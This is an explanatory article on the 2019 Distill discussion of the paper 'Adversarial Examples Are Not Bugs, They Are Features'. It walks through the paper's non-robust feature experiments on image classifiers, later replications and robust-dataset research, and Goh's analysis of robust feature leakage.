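# The 2019 Distill discussion of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features"

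## The claim under discussion: non-robust features and the experiments behind it

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gives the wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers. For example, an altered photograph of a dog looks unchanged to a person, but the classifier's answer changes from "dog" to "cat". Researchers first reported the effect in deep neural networks in the early 2010s and have since found it in many other kinds of model, but they have had more difficulty explaining it.

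In May 2019, six researchers at MIT proposed an explanation of adversarial examples based on the data rather than the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary image datasets contain patterns that predict the correct label well, but that people cannot see and a tiny change to the image can reverse. They called these patterns non-robust features. In their view, a classifier learns these features because they help it classify images, and an attacker fools the classifier by altering them. In August 2019, Distill, an online machine-learning journal, published six comments on the paper together with the authors' replies. The commenters assume that readers know the paper's vocabulary and experiments.

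### Attacks, and training against them

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture could easily change the answer, so researchers limit the size of the change. They call this limit epsilon, or the perturbation size, and measure the change in one of two ways. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The L2 norm is the length of the change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

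The MIT group mostly used the L2 norm, with an epsilon of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog and truck. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attacker who changed all of them equally could move each by about 0.009, or a little more than two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

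The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker needs access to the model because the attack uses the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the image, which shows how much the model's error would rise or fall if each pixel value changed slightly. In the targeted version, described in Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), the attacker picks the wrong class that the model should output and repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that class. If a step would move the image beyond the allowed distance from the original, the attacker projects it back to the edge of the permitted region.

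Ordinary models have almost no defence against this. Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. Its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classified correctly, was 95.25%. Its robust accuracy, the share it classified correctly under attack, was 4.49% at epsilon 0.25 and 0% at epsilon 0.5.

The main defence is adversarial training. In normal training the model's parameters change so as to reduce the average loss on the training images. In adversarial training they change so as to reduce the average of the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause:

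E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the image, y its label, δ the perturbation and L the loss. In practice, the trainer runs a short PGD attack on each batch of images (seven steps in the MIT experiments) and updates the model on the attacked versions, which makes it robust. The MIT group's robust ResNet-50 scored 90.83% on clean images, 82.48% under attack at epsilon 0.25 and 70.90% at 0.5. Robust training lowered clean accuracy by between four and five points but made the model much more resistant to attack.

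### Explanations before 2019

Much of the earlier literature treated adversarial examples as flukes. Some researchers blamed high dimension. For certain distributions of data in thousands of dimensions, any boundary between classes provably passes close to a large share of the points, so no classifier could withstand small perturbations. Others blamed overfitting or a shortage of data. Tanay and Griffin suggested that the learned boundary extends past the region where the data lie and can tilt until it runs close to them. Schmidt and colleagues described a theoretical setting in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the dimension. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out that neural networks behave almost linearly over short distances, so many tiny changes to the input add up.

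If any of these explanations were complete, making a classifier robust would be a separate problem from making it accurate. Better regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting) or some cleaning of the inputs might solve it without losing anything useful.

Several observations fit this picture badly. Adversarial training produces fairly robust models on standard datasets, so geometry does not rule them out. Less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. An adversarial example made for one model also often fools another, even one with a different architecture and separately drawn training data. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* likens an overfitted network to a program that passes its test suite but has bugs wherever the tests did not reach. As the essay notes, though, different hastily written programs would be unlikely to have the same bug, whereas different networks often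 give the same wrong class for the same adversarial example.

### What counts as a feature

The MIT group's central claim is that classifiers are vulnerable to attack because they respond to patterns in the data that actually help them classify new images. To make this claim precise, the group needed a definition of a feature that does not depend on what people see in a picture.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" considers two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. It defines a feature as any function from images to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. A measure of how furry an image is would be a feature, if someone could write it as a function. A weighted sum of pixel values would also be a feature, even if it meant nothing to people.

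A feature is ρ-useful, for some positive number ρ, if it correlates with the correct label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation the attacker may apply:

E[ inf over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

The "inf" (infimum) means that for each image the attacker chooses the allowed δ that pushes the feature furthest in the wrong direction. A useful, non-robust feature has a clearly positive correlation with the label on natural images but fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0, which means the attacker can make that correlation negative.

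Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label. If an attacker working within epsilon can shift its value by 0.1 on any image, the worst-case correlation is 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can shift it by 1, the worst case is −0.4, and a model that relies on the feature will tend to get the answer wrong. The feature is equally helpful on clean images in both cases. Human perception matters only in the choice of epsilon, which is set so small that people do not notice the change; the definition itself does not mention visibility.

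In this framework a classifier is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, and its prediction is the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its correlation with the label, so it does not favour robust features over fragile ones. Adversarial training penalises fragile features because an attacker can change the input so that they push the total towards the wrong answer.

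Two commenters criticized the definitions. Nakkiran calls the notion of a non-robust feature vacuous. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, constructs features that meet the formal definition only by combining a useful robust part with a useless fragile one. The MIT authors accept that their definitions allow such combinations and rely on the experiments, which they consider stronger evidence.

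"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" also analyzes a case simple enough to solve on paper. Two classes of points follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with opposite means, +μ and −μ, and a shared covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely the points spread in each direction. The best classifier computes the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ, and the inverse Σ⁻¹ gives heavy weight to directions in which the data hardly vary. A step in such a direction is short in the L2 norm but long by the classifier's measure of distance, and a non-robust feature here amounts to this mismatch. For a fixed total spread, the vulnerability is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, adversarial training keeps the means unchanged and blends Σ with the identity matrix, which makes the classifier less sensitive to changes in the directions where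 the data hardly vary.

### Filtering a dataset through a model

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, let alone delete some of them by hand. "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" instead uses a trained network as a filter, keeping whatever the network represents and scrambling the rest. The paper builds two training sets this way, D_R from a robust model and D_NR from a standard one.

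Take a photograph of a dog from the CIFAR-10 training set. To make its D_R counterpart, the authors run it through the robust model and record the activations in the second-to-last layer, written g(x). These are the numbers from which the network's final, linear step computes its answer, so in the terms of the framework they are the features the network uses. The authors then pick another training image at random, say a truck, and alter the truck by gradient descent until its activations match the dog's as closely as possible:

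minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖ over x_r

The optimisation takes 1,000 steps. The truck image may change by any amount, as long as its pixel values stay in the valid range, so the result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The resulting image goes into D_R with the label "dog". The robust model responds mainly to patterns that survive perturbation, so matching its activations requires putting a recognisable dog into the picture.

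The recipe for D_NR is the same, except that g comes from the standard model. The truck's activations again come to match the dog's, but the image stays closer to a truck. It also gets the label "dog", which looks wrong to a human viewer.

The authors choose starting images at random, without regard to the dog's label, so whatever the optimisation leaves unchanged from the truck image should not help predict that label. This assumes that matching one set of features does not disturb the others, an assumption the authors state openly but cannot enforce.

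They then trained new classifiers on each set in the ordinary way, with no adversarial training, and tested them on the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Ilyas and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Training method and data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, epsilon 0.25 | Robust accuracy, epsilon 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
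| Standard training, D_R | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, D_NR | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The D_R classifier was trained without adversarial examples, yet it correctly classifies nearly half of the attacked images at epsilon 0.25, compared with fewer than one in twenty for a classifier trained normally on the original photographs. Attacks with as many as 2,500 PGD steps, and a second type of attack, lowered its accuracy by no more than two points. The classifier is still much weaker than the robust model used as the filter, especially at epsilon 0.5. Part of this shortfall is the ordinary gap between training images and unseen ones. At epsilon 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the D_R training images and 62.49% on unseen images rebuilt by the same procedure. It drops further, to about 48%, on natural test images because the rebuilt images differ from natural ones.

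When the optimisation started from random noise instead of another photograph, the classifier trained on D_R performed about as well as before (84.10% clean accuracy, 48.27% under attack at epsilon 0.25). The D_NR classifier's clean accuracy dropped to 45.60%, perhaps because its training images were too unlike real photographs.

D_R shows that standard training does not inevitably produce a fragile classifier and that the contents of the dataset matter. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because building the dataset required an adversarially trained model. The authors compare the procedure to distillation, in which a new model learns to behave like an old one. They checked that the results hold when the two models have different architectures, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encode the old model's weights.

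The D_NR result is suggestive but not conclusive, because a standard model presumably uses visible patterns as well as invisible ones. Its activations carry both, so a classifier trained on D_NR could be relying on either. Testing whether the fragile patterns are useful by themselves required images in which nothing else predicted the label.

### Learning from adversarial examples with the wrong labels

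To build D_rand from the same photograph of a dog, the authors pick a target class at random, say cat. They run 100 steps of PGD against a standard classifier to make it output "cat", keeping the image within an L2 distance of 0.5 from the original. The picture still looks like a dog, but they label it "cat" and add it to the new training set. Other dog pictures may be labeled "ship" or "airplane", so the labels in the finished set look random to a human.

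In D_rand, images of dogs receive every label about equally often, so robust features such as a dog's visible shape have almost no correlation with the assigned labels. A small correlation remains because PGD can also push robust features slightly towards the target class. Each push is far too small to change what the image shows, but the pushes go in a consistent direction across tens of thousands of images, so a network might learn something from them.

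D_det rules out this possibility by always using the next class on the list as the target, instead of choosing one at random. CIFAR-10 lists deer, dog and frog in that order, so every dog photograph in the training set is perturbed towards "frog" and labelled "frog". The images labelled "dog" are all photographs of deer perturbed towards "dog".

In D_det, dog shapes predict the label "frog" perfectly, and shape is a strong signal that is easy to learn. But a network that learned it would answer "frog" when shown an ordinary photograph of a dog, and would score close to zero on the original test set. A small consistent push on the robust features would not prevent this, because a robust feature is by definition one that the perturbation cannot reverse. The visible features of each image are therefore evidence against the true meaning of its assigned label, and only the perturbation supports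 it. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one of the main reasons for building D_det in addition to D_rand.

The authors trained new classifiers on both sets and tested them on ordinary images with ordinary labels. They ran the experiment on CIFAR-10 and also on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs from the ImageNet collection sorted into nine broad groups such as dog, bird and insect, with epsilon at 3. The clean accuracies in Ilyas and colleagues are as follows:

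| Image collection | Trained on original data | Trained on D_rand | Trained on D_det |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.6% | 87.9% | 64.4% |

The D_det classifier reaches more than 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives 10%, even though every label in its training set is wrong by human standards.

The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 figures, which come from ten classes of equal size. According to the class ranges in the paper's appendix, the dog group includes 118 of the 203 original ImageNet classes. Unless the test set was balanced, always answering "dog" would be right about 58% of the time, which makes 64.4% look less impressive. But training on D_det does not encourage a classifier to default to "dog", because every dog image in that set has a different label.

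A further check in the paper's appendix makes the CIFAR-10 result more persuasive. The authors also scored the D_det classifier against shifted labels, under which "frog" is the right answer for a dog. It matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of test images and the true labels on 43.7%. So the network learned something from shape but considerably more from the perturbations, even though shape perfectly predicted its training labels.

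They also rebuilt both datasets with a robust model as the target of the attack. Perturbations within epsilon seldom change a robust model's answer, so they should carry little information about the target class. The classifier trained on this version of D_det got 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because it had learned to match the shapes to the shifted labels. This is probably the most informative control, since the procedure, labelling rule and perturbation size were unchanged, and the effect vanished once the perturbations no longer came from a standard model. Training on the new version of D_rand gave 25.2% on the true labels, which is above chance and fits with the worry that random labels let some visible signal through.

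The test set was another possible problem, since researchers have tuned models against the CIFAR-10 test set for years. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images that Recht and colleagues collected, the D_rand classifier scored 55% and the D_det classifier 44%. Nakkiran replicated the D_det experiment with different attack settings and also got accuracy well above chance.

### Why attacks transfer

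If the fragile patterns lie in the data, they can help explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained separately on the same kind of images will tend to learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network will reverse it for the other.

The paper predicted from this that some architectures should be better than others at picking up the particular patterns a ResNet-50 uses. Those architectures should learn more from a D_det set built with a ResNet-50 and, when trained on normal data, be easier to fool with attacks designed for a ResNet-50. The paper tested this on five architectures (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself). Clean test accuracy after training on D_det fell between 25% and 50%. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 fooled standard classifiers of these architectures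 between 60% and 100% of the time. Architectures that reached higher accuracy on D_det also tended to be fooled more often. The pattern held in a stricter version, suggested by Nakkiran, where an attack counted as a success only if the second model output the exact class the attacker had aimed for.

Five points are weak evidence of a trend, and one of them is the source architecture. A sceptic could also argue that some networks resemble a ResNet-50 more than others do, and so share its quirks. Shared quirks would explain the transfer but not the networks' accuracy on real photographs, because a quirk with no counterpart in those photographs would not help a network classify them.

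### World 1 and World 2

That last point is central to the argument, and Engstrom and colleagues describe it in their replies as a choice between two accounts of what an adversarial perturbation does.

In World 1, perturbations exploit bugs. The model puts a large weight on some function of the image that predicts nothing about natural photographs. The attacker makes this function slightly positive or slightly negative, and the large weight turns that small change into a different answer. Such a bug could come from overfitting or from the way a network stores information. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explores a mechanism of the second kind, in which a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has neurons, so changing one feature also changes others.

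In World 2, perturbations exploit features. The perturbation that changes the model's label from "dog" to "frog" adds a faint pattern that also appears in real photographs of frogs, and the model was right to associate that pattern with frogs.

The two pictures lead to different predictions about D_det. Suppose World 1 holds, and a new network trains on the dogs labelled "frog". If it learns the quirk the attacker exploited, it will score around 10% on the test set, which is chance, because the quirk doesn't help classify unaltered photographs. If it learns that dog shapes mean "frog", it will score around zero. No mixture of the two would get it much above chance. The actual score was 43.7%, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in natural images and go with the correct label there.

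The inference is strong, but it is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It applies to perturbations that PGD finds against standard models, and a footnote in the paper leaves open the possibility that some adversarial examples have other causes. It also doesn't show how much a normally trained classifier relies on non-robust features. A network can reach 43.7% accuracy when those features are the only helpful signal, but that figure is not their share of the 95.3% reached on the original data, where robust and non-robust features agree and the network could be relying mostly on either.

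The argument in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" requires only that useful non-robust features exist. As long as the data contains such features and nothing in training discourages their use, the paper argues, models would remain open to attack even if every bug were removed. The paper also draws a conclusion about interpretability, the effort to explain in human terms why a model gives the answers it does. If a classifier depends partly on patterns that people cannot perceive, an explanation that people find meaningful will leave out some of what the classifier uses. The paper argues that fixing this requires building human preferences about features into the model during training.

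## How the discussion was run and whether the experiments replicated

The paper appeared on 6 May 2019, and Distill published the discussion on 6 August. The journal had wanted to try a "discussion article" for several years, at the suggestion of Ferenc Huszár, who discusses papers on his blog. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Distill hoped to improve on private blog posts with an organised forum, which might encourage researchers to put effort into other people's work and would let everyone comment and respond before the final version came out.

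Chris Olah edited the comments and ran the process, and Ludwig Schubert prepared the responses for publication. The editors found some commenters already trying to understand the results and approached others for their expertise. Six people wrote six comments: Goh wrote two, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks wrote one together, and Reiichiro Nakano, Nakkiran and Eric Wallace wrote one each. The MIT authors answered every comment and ran some new experiments in response. Some commenters spent weeks replicating results, and some changed their minds about non-robust features as they worked, occasionally more than once.

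The paper also went through ordinary peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its published meta-review is one short paragraph that praises the paper and asks Ilyas and colleagues to make the changes they had proposed. A meta-review only summarizes longer reviews, so comparing it with the Distill discussion makes Distill look somewhat better than it should. Still, two of the Distill commenters reran experiments from the paper, which conference reviewers rarely do.

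### How a weak attack misleads

Results in research on adversarial examples are especially likely to be proved wrong later. An attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within the allowed distance, or because the attack missed one that does. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the model's real robustness, and a weak attack makes a fragile model look robust. The same people usually build the defence and choose the attack, and even careful researchers can choose a weak attack by accident.

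This problem affects some of the MIT experiments more than others. The authors scored D_rand and D_det by clean accuracy, which a weak attack could not have inflated. A weak attack would have put less of the target class's pattern into the training images, which probably would have lowered the scores. But the main claim about D_R concerns robust accuracy, so it depends on the quality of the attack.

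### The 2019 replications

Goh and Nakkiran each reimplemented the experiments with wrongly labelled adversarial examples. Goh reproduced both D_rand and D_det with L2 attacks, while Nakkiran reproduced D_det with L2 and L-infinity attacks. Both were initially sceptical, which makes their success more persuasive. Nakkiran stressed that the effect was easy to produce and survived many changes to the set-up. According to the Distill discussion, no replication attempt failed, and the MIT group helped considerably by releasing its code, models and datasets.

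D_R was checked less thoroughly. Nakkiran used ordinary training on the released copy of the dataset and found that the resulting models seemed meaningfully robust. This confirmed the result for those images, but did not test whether another group could build a robust dataset from its own robust model. The discussion lists no replication of D_NR.

### The 2026 replication

A fuller replication came in January 2026. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated all four experiments on CIFAR-10, again with a ResNet-50. Their clean accuracies compare with the original ones as follows:

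| Training method and data | Clean accuracy, 2019 | Clean accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original data | 95.25% | 94.1% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 90.83% | 87.8% |
| Standard training, D_rand | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| Standard training, D_det | 43.7% | 33.4% |
| Standard training, D_NR | 87.68% | 81.5% |
| Standard training, D_R | 85.40% | 84.5% |

The D_det figure is about ten points lower than in 2019 but still more than three times what guessing would give. Differences in method may explain the drop. For example, Crawford and colleagues generally used L-infinity attacks and trained with random crops, flips and colour changes, whereas the MIT group built D_det with an L2 attack and trained on it without such changes. The main finding, that a network can learn something useful from these wrongly labelled images, still holds.

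The D_R result was much weaker. Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy with a 100-step PGD attack under the L-infinity norm, where 3/255 means that no pixel value may move by more than three brightness steps out of 255:

| Training method and data | Robust accuracy at 3/255 | At 8/255 | At 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original data | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Adversarial training, original data | 83.2% | 61.6% | 14.2% |
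| Standard training, D_NR | 3.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Standard training, D_R | 42.2% | 2.0% | 1.7% |

At 3/255, the model trained on D_R has about half the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained one. Its robust accuracy falls to 9.3% at 5/255, and at 8/255 it does no better than the model trained on D_NR.

Some of this decline reflects a harder test. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 makes a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the largest in the MIT group's tests. But 8/255 is also the perturbation size Crawford and colleagues used to train the robust model that served as their filter. The fair comparison is therefore with the 2019 results at epsilon 0.5, the size the MIT group used to train its robust model. At that size, the MIT group's D_R model already had less than a third of the robust model's accuracy under attack.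 The replication's D_R model had almost no robustness.

The same group repeated the test on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with a smaller network. At a perturbation size of 5/255, standard training gave 17.5% robust accuracy, training on a robust version of the dataset gave 37.5%, and adversarial training gave 82.1%. At 8/255 the figures were 4.0%, 12.7% and 63.2%. The robust dataset improved accuracy at both sizes, but by only a small part of the improvement from adversarial training.

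### Do non-robust features come back?

The gap may exist because D_R removes non-robust features but does not protect against bugs, the quirks of one particular network. Crawford and colleagues found little support for this explanation. They used a measure based on whether an attack also misleads other networks trained the same way, and by that measure most of the successful attacks on the D_R model at 8/255 worked by changing predictive features.

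Crawford and colleagues then built what they call a second-order robust dataset by repeating the procedure that had produced D_R, this time using the network trained on D_R as the filter. If that network had learned only robust features, altering an image to match the network's activations for a dog should have produced a visible dog. Instead, the altered images mostly still looked like the starting images, as they do in D_NR. They concluded that non-robust features had re-emerged during ordinary training on D_R.

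Their explanation is that a dataset does not determine which features a network computes. A robust feature can be built out of many useful non-robust ones. Suppose a robust model recognises a dog partly by the shape of its ears. An image rebuilt to match that model will contain ears, along with the fine edges and textures that make them up. A new network can classify the image from those small details. Ordinary training does not penalise this, but adversarial training does, because the attacker keeps disrupting the details.

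This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The second-order test relies on looking at sample images, and a network that small perturbations can fool will, almost by definition, use features that small perturbations can reverse. The result also doesn't show where those features came from. The original optimisation may have failed to remove them, since Ilyas and colleagues had no direct way to make the unwanted features useless, or the new network may have assembled them from parts of robust features.

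### Stronger attacks on the robust dataset

Two earlier papers had already questioned D_R by attacking it harder. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, set out to design a robust dataset directly. They worked with kernel regression, a method that can approximate very wide neural networks and whose predictions follow from a formula:

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

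Here X and Y are the training images and labels, and K measures how similar two sets of images are. Because the formula contains the training data, one can calculate how a small change to a training image would affect the model's predictions. Their algorithm repeatedly attacks a batch of images and then adjusts the training images and labels to reduce the model's error on the attacked batch. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the robust accuracy of one such kernel model under PGD rose from 0.07% to 42.94%, while its clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

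However, much of this robustness disappeared under other attacks. If the loss is almost flat around an image, the gradient is close to zero and gives a PGD attacker little guidance, even when an allowed perturbation would fool the model. Researchers had mostly seen this effect, called obfuscated gradients, in defences that modify the model, but Tsilivis and colleagues found that training data alone can cause it. They re-examined models trained on D_R and found vanishing gradients there too. Once the allowed perturbation was large enough, these models failed against attacks that don't depend on gradients and against attacks adapted to the model.

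The MIT group's checks could easily have missed this, because its longer PGD attacks and its second attack, which used the Carlini–Wagner loss, both rely on gradients.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found a problem with the re-examination itself. Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of randomly flipping, cropping or recolouring training images. The MIT group had used augmentation for D_R. Li and colleagues trained networks on a robust version of CIFAR-10 with different kinds of augmentation and tested them with AutoAttack, a set of diverse attacks that needs no tuning:

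| Augmentation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 norm | Robust accuracy, L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.82% | 8.24% | 4.27% |
| Flips | 79.77% | 14.23% | 8.45% |
| Crops | 80.27% | 18.83% | 12.47% |
| Flips and crops | 81.79% | 19.49% | 12.37% |
| Flips, crops and colour changes | 82.51% | 20.76% | 12.76% |

The L2 attacks used an epsilon of 0.5 and the L-infinity attacks an epsilon of 4/255. Augmentation more than doubled robust accuracy under both norms but raised clean accuracy by less than five percentage points. With full augmentation, robust accuracy under L2 was 20.76%, close to the 21.85% that the MIT group measured with PGD in 2019, although the networks were different. When Li and colleagues compared the two attacks directly under the L-infinity norm, robust accuracy was 14.35% with PGD and 12.37% with AutoAttack.

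These figures suggest that the robustness reported in 2019 was mostly real at the perturbation sizes the MIT group tested, and that weak attacks inflated it only slightly. The more serious problem is that the robustness was always small. Ordinary PGD at 8/255 was enough to bring Crawford and colleagues' D_R model down to 2.0%.

Li and colleagues also found that D_R gave little robustness under methods that learn without labels. They concluded that the data is not the only source of vulnerability and that robust features alone may not be enough to make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues instead attribute the same gap to the difficulty of putting robust features into a dataset in a form that standard training will learn. They therefore don't think the gap shows that a model that really used robust features would still have some other weakness. Both groups agree that ordinary training on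 D_R should not be expected to match adversarial training.

### Can robustness come from the data alone?

In *Towards Robust Dataset Learning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) produced a better dataset than D_R by optimising the training images. Their algorithm updates a classifier on the current version of the dataset, attacks the original photographs to find inputs that fool this classifier, and then changes the dataset's images, but not their labels, to reduce the classifier's loss on those inputs. On CIFAR-10, a classifier trained normally on the result reached 59.52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at an L2 epsilon of 0.25. They compare this with 48.20% for D_R, the same figure that the MIT group had reported using PGD.

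Wu and colleagues also prove that, in a simple case, the best dataset under their objective leads ordinary training to a robust classifier. The original data in this case has one strong feature that matches the label (+1 or −1) up to 97.5% of the time, plus 10,000 weak features that each lean towards the label by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear classifier trained on this data can exceed 99% accuracy by pooling the weak features. But an attacker who shifts every feature by 0.08 reverses all the weak ones and cuts accuracy to below 0.2%, while barely changing the strong one. The two kinds of feature are separate inputs here, which makes the task much easier than it is with photographs, where robust and fragile patterns share the same pixels.

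More recent work has combined this aim with dataset distillation, which differs from model distillation and compresses a large training set into a much smaller synthetic one. *DD-RobustBench* (2024) reports that models trained on distilled datasets were more robust than models trained on the originals, and that smaller distilled sets gave better robust accuracy. *Robust Dataset Distillation by Matching Adversarial Trajectories* (2025) adds adversarial training to the process that produces the synthetic images. Models trained on those images become more robust without adversarial training of their own, though the paper describes the work as an exploratory step.

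In most of these methods, "from data alone" describes only the final stage. The MIT group needed an adversarially trained model to build D_R, Wu and colleagues attack a classifier throughout the construction, and the 2025 method uses adversarial training before generating the synthetic images. Someone still has to find harmful perturbations, even if the person who later trains on the dataset does not. This can be useful because many people could train on one robust dataset without repeating that search, but it gives little reason to think that ordinary data collection or cleaning would produce the same effect.

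The later tests also weaken an argument that Engstrom and colleagues at MIT made in the Distill exchange. They presented D_R as a counterexample to any claim that a standard ingredient of training, such as the ResNet architecture or the usual optimiser, makes models vulnerable to adversarial examples whatever the dataset. D_R does show that the dataset affects how vulnerable a model is. In the 2026 replication, standard training on D_R instead of the original images raised robust accuracy at 3/255 from 3.7% to 42.2%. But the resulting model still had almost no robustness at 8/255, so D_R does not rule out that standard training leaves networks vulnerable to somewhat larger perturbations on any realistic dataset.

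## Goh on whether the perturbations leak robust features

The D_rand result might have an explanation that doesn't involve patterns people cannot see. An attack towards "cat" may also make a picture of a dog very slightly more cat-like in the ordinary sense, for example by adding a trace of pointed ears, and a new network could learn to recognise real cats from the average trace. The 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 would then come partly, or even mostly, from robust features in tiny doses. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, gave this effect its name and tried to measure it. (Nakkiran also writes about adversarial examples that "leak" features, but he means non-robust ones.)

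### How a small push can teach the right answer

In their reply to Goh, Engstrom and colleagues describe a feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. If the attacker can shift it by at most 0.1, it is clearly a robust feature. Write the label "cat" as +1 and "dog" as −1, and suppose the attacker always pushes the feature towards the label that the image will get in the new training set. There are four cases:

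| Original image | New label | Feature after the attack | Feature × label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat (+1) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Cat | Dog (−1) | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Cat (+1) | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Dog | Dog (−1) | −1.1 | 1.1 |

With random labels, as in D_rand, all four cases are equally common. The feature's correlation with the new label is zero before the attack. After the attack, the average of the last column is 0.1. If the label is always wrong, as in D_det, only the two middle cases occur and the average is −0.9.

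Even a correlation of 0.1 can matter a great deal. A simple linear classifier trained on the random labels would give the feature a small positive weight, because the feature correlates positively with those labels. On unaltered images, where the feature is exactly 1 or −1, any positive weight is enough to classify every cat and dog correctly. If the classifier were trained on the flipped labels instead, it would learn a negative weight and get every unaltered image wrong.

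A more flexible model might not benefit from the leak. It could fit the random labels perfectly by labeling 1.1 and −0.9 "cat" and 0.9 and −1.1 "dog". This rule is useless on clean images, whose values of 1 and −1 each lie halfway between a "cat" value and a "dog" value. So a network trained on a dataset with leaked robust features may not rely on them.

### Ten features with a guarantee

To test for leakage, one needs features that are known to be robust. Goh took them from a linear classifier that he had trained to be robust on CIFAR-10. It has one feature per class, and each is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = w·x. The advantage of linear features is that nobody has to attack them to find out how robust they are. Within an L2 distance of epsilon, the most damaging perturbation is a step of length epsilon directly against the weights, which lowers the feature by epsilon times the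 length of the weight vector. The correlation that survives the worst attack is therefore

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖w‖

For example, a feature with a correlation of 0.3 and a weight vector of length 0.8 keeps a correlation of at least 0.1 when epsilon is 0.25.

The MIT group had defined robust features only for two classes, so Goh proposed two ways to extend the definition to ten. Under the first, a feature counts as robust if, for at least one class, no perturbation of L2 size 0.25 makes its correlation with membership of that class negative. Under the second, a feature counts as robust if it comes from a model whose predictions stay the same within that distance for at least 80% of test images. A model can meet this second condition while making many mistakes. Goh's ten features satisfied both definitions.

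The radius of 0.25 is half the perturbation size that Ilyas and colleagues used to build their CIFAR-10 datasets. A feature that counts as robust at 0.25 could be non-robust at 0.5, the size that matters for D_rand. This is probably a minor problem in practice, because the attack in D_rand targets a deep network and isn't designed to push directly against Goh's weights.

Goh then trained two linear classifiers using only these ten features, one on D_rand and one on D_det, and tested both on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. Because D_rand's labels are random, a linear classifier trained on it can learn little except the average push towards each target class. If the pushes towards "cat" tend to point even slightly in the same direction as the robust cat weights, the classifier will do better than chance.

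| Training set | Linear classifier on ten robust features | Full network in Ilyas and colleagues | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_rand | 23.5% | 63.3% | 10% |
| D_det | 6.81% | 43.7% | 10% |

The D_rand classifier scored 13.5 points above chance, so the perturbations carry some robust features of the target class. The D_det classifier scored about three points below chance. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a chance-level score is about 0.3 points, so the shortfall is too large to be luck. The visible features in D_det point to the wrong class and the classifier learned to follow them, as in the always-flipped version of the cat-and-dog example. Its accuracy did not fall to zero because a classifier with ten linear features is a poor one, and some of its mistakes land on the true class.

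### The wrong comparison figure

Goh reports the D_rand result as 23.5% "out of 88%", but the MIT group's D_rand accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%. Goh most likely read the wrong column, since the same table in their paper lists 87.9% for D_rand on Restricted ImageNet. However, the CIFAR-10 accuracy for D_NR, 87.68%, also rounds to 88%. His comparison figure for D_det, 44%, is correct for CIFAR-10.

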